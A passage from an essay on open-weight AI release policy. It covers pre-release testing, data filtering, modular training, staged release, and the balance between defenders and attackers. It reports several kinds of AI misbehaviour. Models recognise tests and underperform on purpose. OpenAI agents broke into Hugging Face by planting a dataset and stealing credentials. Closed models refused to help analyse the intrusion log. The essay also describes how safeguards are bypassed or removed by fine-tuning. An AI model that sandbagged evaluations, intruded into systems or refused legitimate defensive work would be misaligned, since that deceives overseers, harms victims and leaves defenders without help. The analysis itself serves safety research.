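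A developer also cannot test for every kind of attacker. METR notes that OpenAI's study left out the possibility that a biology company with more money might extensively retrain gpt-oss for honest purposes and then publish the result. Anyone could download that version, including people who could not have paid for the training.

### Models that recognise tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide dangerous abilities from testers. When a request looks like part of a test, a model might refuse more often or do worse on purpose, which would make it seem safer to the developer than it is after release.

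Worst-case fine-tuning probably reduces the risk that a model hides a dangerous ability during tests, because a model that holds back on a task such as a hacking puzzle earns less reward than one that solves it. But training can reward only what the model tries. If the model never properly attempts the puzzle, training can't reinforce the ability to solve it, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the model lacks that ability.

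### Test scores and real harm

Most of the biology tests in the gpt-oss study use harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. This avoids publishing a set of weapon-making problems, but a high score doesn't establish that the model could help someone make a weapon. In the trial with 153 novices, AI did not clearly help in the laboratory, although some models at the time could beat experts on written tests.

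A written test can also understate how much a model would help a trained scientist, because it counts a partly correct answer as a failure even if the answer contains the one fact the scientist needed.

Some tests are too hard to be informative. When every model scores 0% on a simulated network, testers can't tell which is closest to succeeding. Running only a few attempts adds to the problem, because a model that fails 20 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That rate would be high enough to be useful to an attacker with hundreds of targets.

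### When the developer judges its own model

OpenAI and Thinking Machines each chose their own tests, interpreted the results and decided whether to publish. Neither seems to have been careless, but a company that has already spent heavily on a model has an incentive to find it safe.

METR's review of the gpt-oss tests shows how outsiders can improve them. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted. One led to a corrected version of ProtocolQA, because the earlier version had overstated the models' performance. Another led OpenAI to train gpt-oss to find deliberate mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill where it trailed the experts most.

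The review was also limited. OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR removed a reference to an earlier draft of the study at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions stayed the same.

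The most serious unresolved problem was that outsiders did not know what score would lead OpenAI to rate a model High. When METR asked, OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning. Without the thresholds, an outsider can check whether OpenAI ran the tests well but not whether gpt-oss passed.

### What a pass and a fail justify

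A developer can conclude more from a pass if the test would have failed most dangerous models. Suppose 5% of models like the one under test are dangerous. A test of the shipped version might fail only 10% of the dangerous ones, because the others refuse harmful requests, and also fail 10% of the safe ones by mistake. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous is still 5%. If a worst-case test fails 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, a pass lowers that chance to about 1.2%.

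Failing that worst-case test would raise the chance that the model is dangerous to about 30%. This is enough to justify holding the weights back while the developer investigates, but not to conclude that the model is dangerous. In the meantime, the developer could perhaps offer the model through a monitored service. A failure by the shipped version is more worrying, since anyone could use the dangerous ability without altering the model.

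A finding that a model falls below some fixed level of danger can become false when better tools appear. A finding that it adds little to existing open models lasts longer, because the same tools will usually improve those models too, but it is a weaker reason to release the model, because the baseline rises with each release. Wallace and colleagues thought it possible that even small open models would eventually reach High.

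### More informative tests

Developers could compare a new model with existing open models more fairly by giving them all the same fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues didn't have the capacity to do this for every existing model. Doing it for only the strongest one or two would still give a much better estimate of the risk the new model adds, and several developers could share the cost.

Testers could also report how a model's dangerous ability rises with the money spent on drawing it out. A single worst-case score doesn't distinguish a model that becomes dangerous for $200 from one that takes $2 million, although far more people could afford to misuse the first. Testers could measure the shipped model, a copy without refusals, and copies trained with budgets of, say, $10,000 and $1 million. The results would help a developer estimate the number of capable misusers, which had a large effect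 on the value of testing in the earlier worked example.

Outside testers need to be able to fine-tune the model, since testers who can only prompt it can do less than anyone who later downloads it. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* recommends this access for checking whether filtering training data makes a model less dangerous and what the model can still learn. The same access would let outsiders repeat a developer's worst-case test instead of reviewing a description of it.

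METR would like developers to publish their thresholds and not change them for each new model. As a compromise for cases where the tests change, it suggests that developers update the thresholds regularly but share them with the public or outside reviewers before testing begins. This would take very little effort, and it would stop developers from choosing thresholds after seeing the results.

Trials with people would cost more and take longer than automated tests, and a developer can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen. But having both novices and trained scientists do harmless laboratory tasks would measure how much a model helps with physical work much better than more written questions would.

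The developer should also keep testing after release, when it can try the same weights with newer tools and warn defenders if the results are worse.

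## Can research make a model safer to release?

A developer may hold back a model that tests show is dangerous, but testing doesn't make the model any safer. The case for studying models before release would be stronger if research could also produce a version that is safe to publish. For open weights, the protection has to be in the weights themselves and survive further training. Researchers have tried keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model, suppressing it after the model has learned it, and confining it to a part that the developer can delete before release.

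### Removing dangerous text before training

A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when it learns from an enormous collection of text. If that text contains nothing about making viruses more dangerous, an attacker can't recover the knowledge by removing the model's refusals and would have to teach it to the model instead.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. As a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, they used expert-written questions about subjects such as virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. They used another language model to compile a list of specialist terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, or 8.42%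 of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

The unfiltered model answered about half of the original multiple-choice questions correctly, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On the second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in the filtered models' common sense, reading comprehension or knowledge of subjects outside biology.

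They then attacked the models by training them on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

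Removing whole documents is crude because it can discard a farming article that mentions salmonella along with a paper on pathogens. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. A small classifier identified the medical tokens, and they either stopped the model from learning to predict those tokens or replaced them with a blank marker.

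With the blank marker, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents weakened it much less, to the level of a model trained with about one thirtieth of the computing. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They became slightly worse at biology, which is closely related to medicine, but the researchers detected no loss in other sciences or the humanities.

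### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if the user pastes in a document or connects the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. This weakness is serious because most of the improvement in OpenAI's worst-case biology tests of gpt-oss came from removing refusals and adding a web browser.

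O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, the attacker could read it without the model's help. That is partly right, but a model can also save the attacker time by finding and explaining papers. The experiment can't measure how much time, because the researchers designed the questions to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract. A real project would involve choosing between many papers and noticing when one is wrong.

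A model may be worse at searching for answers about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search for answers in their own field better than novices do, and that nobody seems to have tested directly whether the same is true of large models. Until someone does, we don't know how much filtering protects against an attacker with a search engine.

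### Safeguards added after training

Filtering training data can't remove dangerous knowledge from a model that has already been trained. Developers would like to remove that knowledge afterwards, a process called unlearning. One common method trains the model to process ordinary text as before but to turn dangerous text into meaningless internal signals. A related method, circuit breaking, diverts the internal signals that dangerous text normally produces.

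Methods such as circuit breaking need no new pretraining and can look very effective at first. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering the pretraining data on multiple-choice questions, as long as nobody altered the model. It also stopped the model from using an abstract that contained the answer, which filtering couldn't do.

A model's safeguards usually fail once someone trains it further. Researchers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked such safeguards, even the best lasted only several hundred training steps. The UK AI Security Institute says that a few dozen examples can undo current methods within minutes. Safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

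The results probably differ because designers prepare for a narrow range of attacks and outsiders try others. More fundamentally, these methods seem to hide knowledge without removing it. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, training on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking. The text contained none of the suppressed biology, so that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected better against several kinds of attack than either method alone. But no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text.

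Some new safeguards are meant for hosted models rather than open weights. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a model that keeps its hazardous knowledge but uses it only after a special marker. The company's server can insert the marker, and a user who types it into a request gets a refusal. This could help a hosted service offer more to approved customers. It would do little after an open release, because whoever runs the weights also controls the server.

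### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering also takes knowledge away from people with good uses for it, such as vaccine researchers. Modular training is meant to avoid this by teaching the model dangerous subjects but storing each one in a separate part. The developer could then offer the complete model to vetted users through a monitored service and publish a copy without the dangerous parts.

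*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of a method meant to confine a model's knowledge of a subject to parameters that can be removed. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved a small share of its parameters for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only those parameters, which the researchers set to zero after training. The method slowed the learning of other subjects by about 6%.

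Researchers at the technology company AE Studio and at Anthropic developed the idea further. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add several small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. In their main experiment, the training worked as follows:

1. When the model reads a virology paper, the shared part and the virology module both process it. The module always learns from the paper, and the shared part learns from it only half the time.
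2. When the model reads ordinary text, the shared part always learns. One time in five, a randomly chosen module is switched on and learns too, so that the shared part works well with or without the modules.
3. After training, the developer deletes the modules that a particular group of users shouldn't have.

The model had 800 million parameters and learned from 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language. Deleting a subject's module left the model about as bad at predicting text on that subject as a model trained without such text, and almost as good as an ordinary model at predicting general text. One training run produced five versions with different abilities, which would have taken five runs with filtering. The pattern held in models of up to 5 billion parameters.

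Modular training is also less affected by labelling mistakes, which are common. Shilov and colleagues report that only 44% of what the *Deep Ignorance* classifier flagged belonged to the target subject. Dangerous documents can also go unlabelled. In a modular model, once a module has begun to specialise in virology, unlabelled virology papers mostly change that module too.

Roland and colleagues tested this by leaving half the training data unlabelled. The filtered models then predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. The figure for the modular model was 60%. Much of a virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which any model needs to know, so 60% is not necessarily a poor result, and we can't use this measure to determine how much useful virology the model has lost.

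The evidence that the removal would survive a serious attack is also weak. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on only about half a million tokens, roughly one six-hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues present open release as a possible use of the method but didn't test it separately, and they don't know whether the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot would weaken the separation. In July 2026 Anthropic called the work promising for open-weight safety, which seems fair, though the company helped produce it.

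Modular training is less useful to a developer that wants to publish only one version. It saves money by replacing several training runs with one, but filtering for a single version also takes only one run. The main remaining advantage of modular training is that it is less sensitive to labeling errors.

### How much retraining is enough?

In all the studies, it took more retraining to teach a model knowledge it had never learned, or to restore knowledge it had stored separately, than to restore knowledge that someone had tried to suppress after the model learned it. The studies differ on how much more.

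| Method | Parameters in the model attacked | Subject removed | Retraining needed, compared with safeguards added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents (O'Brien and colleagues) | 6.9 billion | Biological threats | More than 10 times as much |
| Removing documents (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Biology | About 7 times |
| Removing documents (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 1.5 times |
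| Removing tokens (Rathi and Radford) | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times |
| Deleting a reserved part (Shilov and colleagues) | 254 million | Biology | About 7 times |

The studies used different subjects and different tests of recovery, so we shouldn't expect their numbers to match. But because the results for removing documents range from 1.5 to more than 10, nobody can yet promise a developer a particular level of protection.

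An attack that costs very little is still cheap if its cost rises tenfold. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or about $136 at an assumed $4 an hour for each processor. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models need less retraining as a share of their original training.

An attacker may spend much more on finding the right text than on computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and those were fairly harmless. Collecting dangerous material would take rare expertise. Casper and colleagues are unsure whether this would be a meaningful obstacle, and a state weapons laboratory would probably have such material already.

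Because one altered copy of the model can reach everyone, the safeguard also has to stop the most capable group willing to share its work, which is much harder than stopping a typical user.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Filtering training data works best on specific facts that appear in a small share of documents, such as the result of a particular virus experiment. A model is unlikely to work out that result from general knowledge, and removing the papers that report it can leave the model's other abilities nearly intact.

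Hacking depends more on general skill. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to understand what the code does and notice a case the programmer overlooked. It needs the same skill to fix ordinary bugs, and bug fixing is one of the main reasons people want the model. If a developer removed every hacking manual from the training data, the model could still find flaws, and a user could give it a manual.

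Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the model lost only a small part of its hacking ability. GLM-5.3 learned to hack partly by practising, which filtering documents wouldn't affect. Leaving out that practice might help more than filtering, though practice at ordinary programming probably teaches some of the same skills.

Roland and colleagues' success with cybersecurity is a weak counterexample because their module learned from academic papers on the subject. Deleting it made the model worse at predicting such papers, but that doesn't show the model became worse at breaking into computers. Their result with Lisp suggests that a developer can remove one narrow programming skill and keep the others, but this is of limited use because attackers mostly use the same languages as everyone else.

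Filtering also fails for general behaviour such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. They suspect that such behaviour doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so there is no small set of documents that could be removed to prevent it.

Casper and colleagues find that filtering out an entire scientific field seems to give more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic. Even in biology, therefore, a developer may have to remove a good deal of useful virology to keep out the dangerous part.

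### Gaps that remain

The largest gap is size, since Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the largest model in these experiments. Rathi and Radford found that removal worked better as models grew, as did Roland and colleagues, which is encouraging. But larger models can learn more from each example, so a few missed documents might matter more. Casper and colleagues add that a model may infer a dangerous fact from harmless ones, and that filters have to work in many languages and on images as well as text.

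In the best-known attempt on a much larger model, OpenAI filtered some biology content out of the training data for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues read the company's own tests as showing that the filter was ineffective. This result is hard to learn from because developers rarely disclose how much they removed or how they chose it. They could easily publish those details without publishing the dangerous documents.

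Researchers also lack a standard set of attacks for comparing safeguards. They usually test safeguards by fine-tuning the model, but people can alter a model in many other ways, such as by merging it with another model. A safeguard that survives one kind of change may fail against another. In their review, published in a journal in March 2026, Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear whether safeguards can be made resistant enough to be a meaningful barrier to misuse.

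A developer can also release only part of the model and keep the rest on its own server. This preserves some control, but users would need a constant connection, and attackers can often reconstruct a small missing part. Encrypting the weights so that they work only with the developer's help is further from practical use, since current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters.

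### Delay or investment?

These results justify much more investment in safeguards, and they justify filtering biology out of the training data for future models. They don't justify holding back every capable open-weight model until its safeguards are permanent, because nobody knows when that will happen or whether it can.

Filtering training data costs much less before a model is trained than after. Suppose a finished model would bring a benefit of 100 and has an expected harm of 75, so publishing it now is worth 25. The computing and lost benefits from retraining it on filtered data would total 30, so retraining would be worthwhile only if it prevented more than 40% of the harm. If the developer had filtered the data from the start at a cost of 1, preventing 1.4% of the harm would have been enough. The calculation should also include any benefit the filter might remove, for instance to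 vaccine researchers.

Delay makes more sense for a model that fails a test for dangerous biology. In the original worked example, the expected harm was 250, and withholding the model was better than releasing it. Retraining at a cost of 30 would make release worthwhile only if it prevented more than 72% of the harm. Filtering might prevent that much harm from people who can't retrain a model, but none of these experiments measured how much it would prevent. For hacking, a reduction as small as Moonshot's would almost certainly not be enough.

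Tse and colleagues recommend a similar distinction. They would allow restricted or staged release when the risk is tolerable only with safeguards, and would suspend release when a model crosses a red line. They also say developers should treat estimates of the remaining risk as more uncertain for open-weight models, because the safeguards may not last.

If a model fails safety testing, its developer can use the delay to train a filtered or modular version, then let outside testers retrain it and connect it to a search engine. If the new version still adds little danger, the developer can publish it and keep the original on a monitored service.

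## What is lost by waiting?

While a developer tests or retrains a model, nobody outside the company can use the weights. The worked example put the benefit of a release at 100 and the loss from testing at 5, including the benefits missed during the delay, but those numbers were invented. The actual loss from waiting depends on what people can do with published weights that they can't do through a hosted service, and on how long they wait.

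### What people can do only with the weights

Research on the dangers of open weights needs open weights. Dombrowski and colleagues could measure the effects of removing a model's safeguards only because Meta and Alibaba had published the Llama and Qwen models. Tse and colleagues point out that researchers also need the weights for interpretability, the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. With their own copy, outsiders can check a developer's claims and attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use. A developer could give the weights to selected researchers early, but it would then be deciding who tests its model.

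Open weights also protect privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' records to anyone. A hosted service can promise not to keep the records, but the hospital has to trust that promise, and a provider that monitors for misuse has a reason to keep them. The hospital's copy also keeps working if the developer changes its terms. Businesses that relied on Claude Fable 5 lost it for 19 days in June 2026, which can't happen to someone who has the weights.

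Open-weight models are often cheaper too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's model scored 60 on a general ability index at an average cost of $0.68 per task, while Claude Opus 5 scored 63 at $2.34. A company running 100,000 such tasks a month would pay $68,000 instead of $234,000. Openness explains only part of the price difference, since the closed model Grok 4.6 scored 61 at $0.84. Z.ai was also selling GLM-5.3 through its own service before it published the weights, so customers didn't have to wait for the lower price. Publication matters more for later prices, because other companies can then host the model and compete with Z.ai.

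If all capable models were closed, a handful of companies would decide who could use them, for what purposes and at what price. Open release reduces that control, which is its hardest benefit to measure. A short delay hardly affects this benefit. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones at hacking. If the gap is similar elsewhere, two weeks of testing would lengthen it by roughly a tenth, but a nine-month hold would more than double it.

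### The July letter and Anthropic's answer

In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, American officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories that day. CBS News gives a figure of more than 70, which probably dates from the first few days. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's August edition lists about 270.

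The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They expect open models to let start-ups and universities build on advanced AI without training their own, to create competition among developers, chip makers and cloud companies, and to free customers from dependence on one supplier. They admit that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they oppose prohibition because they think defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

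The letter favours rigorous evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". Requiring demonstrated harm is the weakest part of its case, because an open model can't be recalled, so protections introduced after it has done harm come too late. The requirement would allow protections against hacking, because attackers have already used open-weight models to break into organisations, but none against a biological attack until one had happened.

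Dario Amodei published Anthropic's answer on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He thinks banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the testing would have to be global, and that China might agree to it because it also has reason to fear biological weapons.

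Amodei accepts much of what the signatories claim about access, competition and customer control. He rejects their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely and that testing before release should settle the matter.

Testing can answer only part of the question, because testers can't easily predict how quickly defenders will react. Amodei has a stronger case when he says that nobody should assume the answer in advance.

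Both sides have a financial interest. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that people use to run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its business. Google and OpenAI, which also sell closed models, at first stayed out but later signed the letter. These interests are a reason to check each side's evidence. The best evidence for the signatories' claim about defenders came from a break-in a few days before the letter.

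### How Hugging Face investigated its intruder

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 got in through a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They then collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion.

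The investigators first sent a log of more than 17,000 actions to closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already containing the attack and reconstructing it with open models when the two companies made contact.

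This is strong evidence that a defender can need open weights at short notice. It also supports the signatories' point about closed models, since the attack came from inside a company that keeps its best models closed. A provider could reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance, but those teams would still have to send it sensitive data during a break-in. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

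The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence against a short delay than against never releasing capable models. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 the month before. If it had waited two more months, Hugging Face would have had to use an older open model, which might have done the same job more slowly. If no company had published a capable model, Hugging Face would have had much worse options.

### Defenders and attackers in cybersecurity

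In cybersecurity, defenders can examine and repair their own code before an attacker sees it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which has some of the same abilities.

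However, finding a flaw is much faster than fixing it. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai's models found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed only 53, about 2%, and was keeping the others confidential while it notified the projects. Some projects had probably fixed their flaws already, but volunteers maintain much open-source software, and a long list of urgent problems can overwhelm them.

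Many owners also don't install published fixes, and Anthropic notes that the flaws left open this way cause a large part of the real harm from hacking. Suppose a flaw affects a million machines, and each month owners fix half of the machines still exposed. If attackers need 30 days to work out an attack from the published fix, they will find 500,000 machines still exposed, but if a model lets them do it in one day, they will find about 977,000.

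Defenders can use AI to work faster too. If they fixed half of the remaining machines every week, only about 51,000 would be exposed after 30 days, but attackers who were ready after one day would find about 906,000. Defenders therefore have to speed up much more than attackers to keep the same protection.

Broad access probably helps organisations like Hugging Face, which have skilled staff and their own servers, and hurts organisations that take months to install a fix. That makes early access for defenders more valuable than release to everyone on the same day, but it only helps if the flaws they find are then fixed.

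### Defenders and attackers in biology

In biology, defence is far slower than attack. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up covid-19 vaccines.

The first half of his comparison is a worry about future models. Attackers also have to do slow physical work, and the trial with 153 novices found no clear benefit from AI in the laboratory. The second half is much better established. Suppose a vaccine takes 24 months to reach most people after the first case, and design takes only two of those months. A model that doubled the speed of design would save one month, because testing, manufacturing and vaccination would take as long as before.

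The claim that defenders need open weights is also much weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. Millions of organisations have computers to protect, and no provider could vet them all. Far fewer laboratories develop vaccines or study dangerous viruses, and governments know about most of them. These laboratories could use a capable model through a monitored service without anyone publishing its weights, though this would be less convenient and less private for them.

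Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has reportedly made a similar distinction. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute discusses a *Wall Street Journal* article in which Zuckerberg argued for basing safety on a balance of power. If powerful AI is widely available, the argument goes, the many people who obey the law can hold back the few who don't, and no government or company can dominate everyone else. According to Wroe, Zuckerberg made an exception for biological threats.

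Wroe argues that a strategy that fails for the most dangerous use can't be very reliable for hacking either, so the exception undermines the whole argument. But defenders can repair software far faster than they can vaccinate a population. His other objections are better. He says that billions of people with powerful AI might never reach a stable balance, or might do great damage before reaching one. He also argues that elected governments could regulate access, so the alternative to open access need not be control by a government and one or two companies.

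A developer publishes one set of weights, so a user who downloads it to defend a network also gets whatever information it contains about biological viruses. Zuckerberg's supporters, and anyone else who wants open models for hacking with an exception for biological weapons, should therefore accept that developers need to test each capable model for dangerous biology before publishing it, and to filter or withhold the ones that fail.

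### GPT-2: nine months in four stages

A developer can delay publishing the weights and still give some people access to the model. Under staged release, it widens access step by step and uses what it learns at each stage to decide on the next.

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt to study a model before open release with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and fill social media with abuse, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models (2019)*. It published a version with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version with 1.5 billion in November. Between these releases, OpenAI gave the larger models to four outside research groups under a legal agreement.

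Outside research groups produced useful evidence about GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged its articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. This finding made OpenAI more cautious. When the researchers later compared versions of the model, readers rated the credibility of the three largest at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 on average. OpenAI cited the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to publish the full model. A group at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.

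Preparing defences went less well. OpenAI's program for detecting GPT-2's writing caught about 95% of the full model's text, although the company had said in August that a usable detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. OpenAI published the model anyway. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse, but this doesn't show whether the delay was the reason or GPT-2 was too weak to be worth misusing.

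By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. CSET describes an independent researcher, Conor Leahy, who announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of the company. Other developers released larger models before November. OpenAI kept to its schedule partly to give others an example of a complete staged release. This was worthwhile as an experiment in careful publishing, but the last few months of waiting probably did little to prevent misuse.

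### GLM-5.3: two weeks, with the weights last

OpenAI released smaller models first, while Z.ai staged access to a single model, GLM-5.3, starting with vetted partners. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 and planned to publish the weights about two weeks later. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that only verified users could use the most sensitive hacking functions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later worked with Z.ai on its risk framework, said that to his knowledge no Chinese company had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

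Z.ai said it would use the two weeks for security assessments and stronger safeguards. It had reason to want more testing, since the page where it published the weights, *GLM-5.3*, says that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". But the page gives no results from safety tests, and some of the new safeguards were filters and monitors that anyone who downloads the model can leave out. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude. The researchers work for a competitor, but CAISI had found similar weaknesses in GLM-5.2.

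The most lasting benefit of those two weeks was therefore probably the chance to warn software projects. Two weeks is enough time to run many tests but very little time to fix hundreds of flaws. Z.ai could have left the release date open until maintainers of the most important projects had issued fixes, with a limit of perhaps three months so that one slow project couldn't block the release.

A staged release also fails if the weights leak. Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion on a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release (2023)*.

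### Who gets access first

Staged release gives some people an advantage, and the developer usually chooses who gets it. Large security companies are obvious choices because they are known and have many customers. A two-person team that maintains a widely used program may need the model more, but it is harder to find and vet. Z.ai criticised closed providers for keeping such tools from small teams, yet it too gave its model to a select group first. It also offered to check open-source projects for flaws, which helps small teams without giving them the model.

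A tester who depends on the developer for access may hesitate to publish bad results. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models (2021)* proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early users instead. Testers could then be franker, and the board could include researchers whom the developer would have overlooked. But the board might be slow, and it would need rules to stop large companies from dominating it.

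The harm to small developers who build products on open-weight models depends on how much earlier a large competitor gets the model. A small firm can probably catch up after a two-week delay, but a competitor with a nine-month lead may have finished a product and signed up the customers before the small firm can begin.

For a small company that trains its own models, the problem is the price of testing, which doesn't shrink with the budget. A set of tests that costs $500,000 would add 0.5% to a training budget of $100 million, but 50% to a budget of $1 million. Amodei's proposed exemption would solve most of this problem, since models trained on small budgets rarely have dangerous abilities. Companies near the threshold would still need a cheap way to show that they were below it.

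Delay can hurt defence as well. Thinking Machines Lab points out that defenders learn by working with capable models, so each stage of a release has to end while the lessons still apply. After nine months, defenders might be preparing for attacks that use a model attackers have already replaced.

### Two weeks, nine months or never

Better open-weight models appear every few months, so delaying a release mainly shortens the time the model is useful. If a model is useful for a year, its benefits might be spread evenly over that year, or start high and fall steadily to zero as newer models replace it.

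| Delay before publication | Loss if the benefits are spread evenly | Loss if the benefits fall steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks, as with GLM-5.3 | 4% | 8% |
| 6 weeks | 12% | 22% |
| 9 months, as with GPT-2 | 75% | 94% |
| Never published | 100% | 100% |

These figures overstate the loss if the developer offers the model on its own service during the delay. Customers can then use the model's abilities, perhaps at the same low price, and wait only for privacy, control and the chance to study the weights. If those made up half of the total benefit, a two-week delay would reduce the total benefit by 2% to 4%.

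The earlier example in which detection and recall averted 70% of the harm shows how long a test can reasonably take. The test added 32.5 in value before subtracting its cost, and the model's total benefit was 100. Counting only the benefits lost during the delay, testing would stop being worthwhile after about 17 weeks if the benefits were spread evenly over a year, or about nine weeks if they fell steadily. Never publishing the model would lose the 52.5 that releasing it after testing was worth.

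Short delays also don't add up from one model to the next. If every developer tested each new model for two weeks, users would get each one two weeks later, but the delay wouldn't grow over the years.

An open-ended hold can still be right. For the more dangerous model in the original example, losing the entire benefit was better than publishing after a test that missed 40% of dangerous models. But such a hold denies hospitals, researchers and small companies nearly everything that open weights offer, so anyone who asks for one should have evidence that the particular model is dangerous. A plausible reason for concern is enough to justify a test that lasts a few weeks, because users lose much less by waiting that long.

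## Who tests before release now, and who must?

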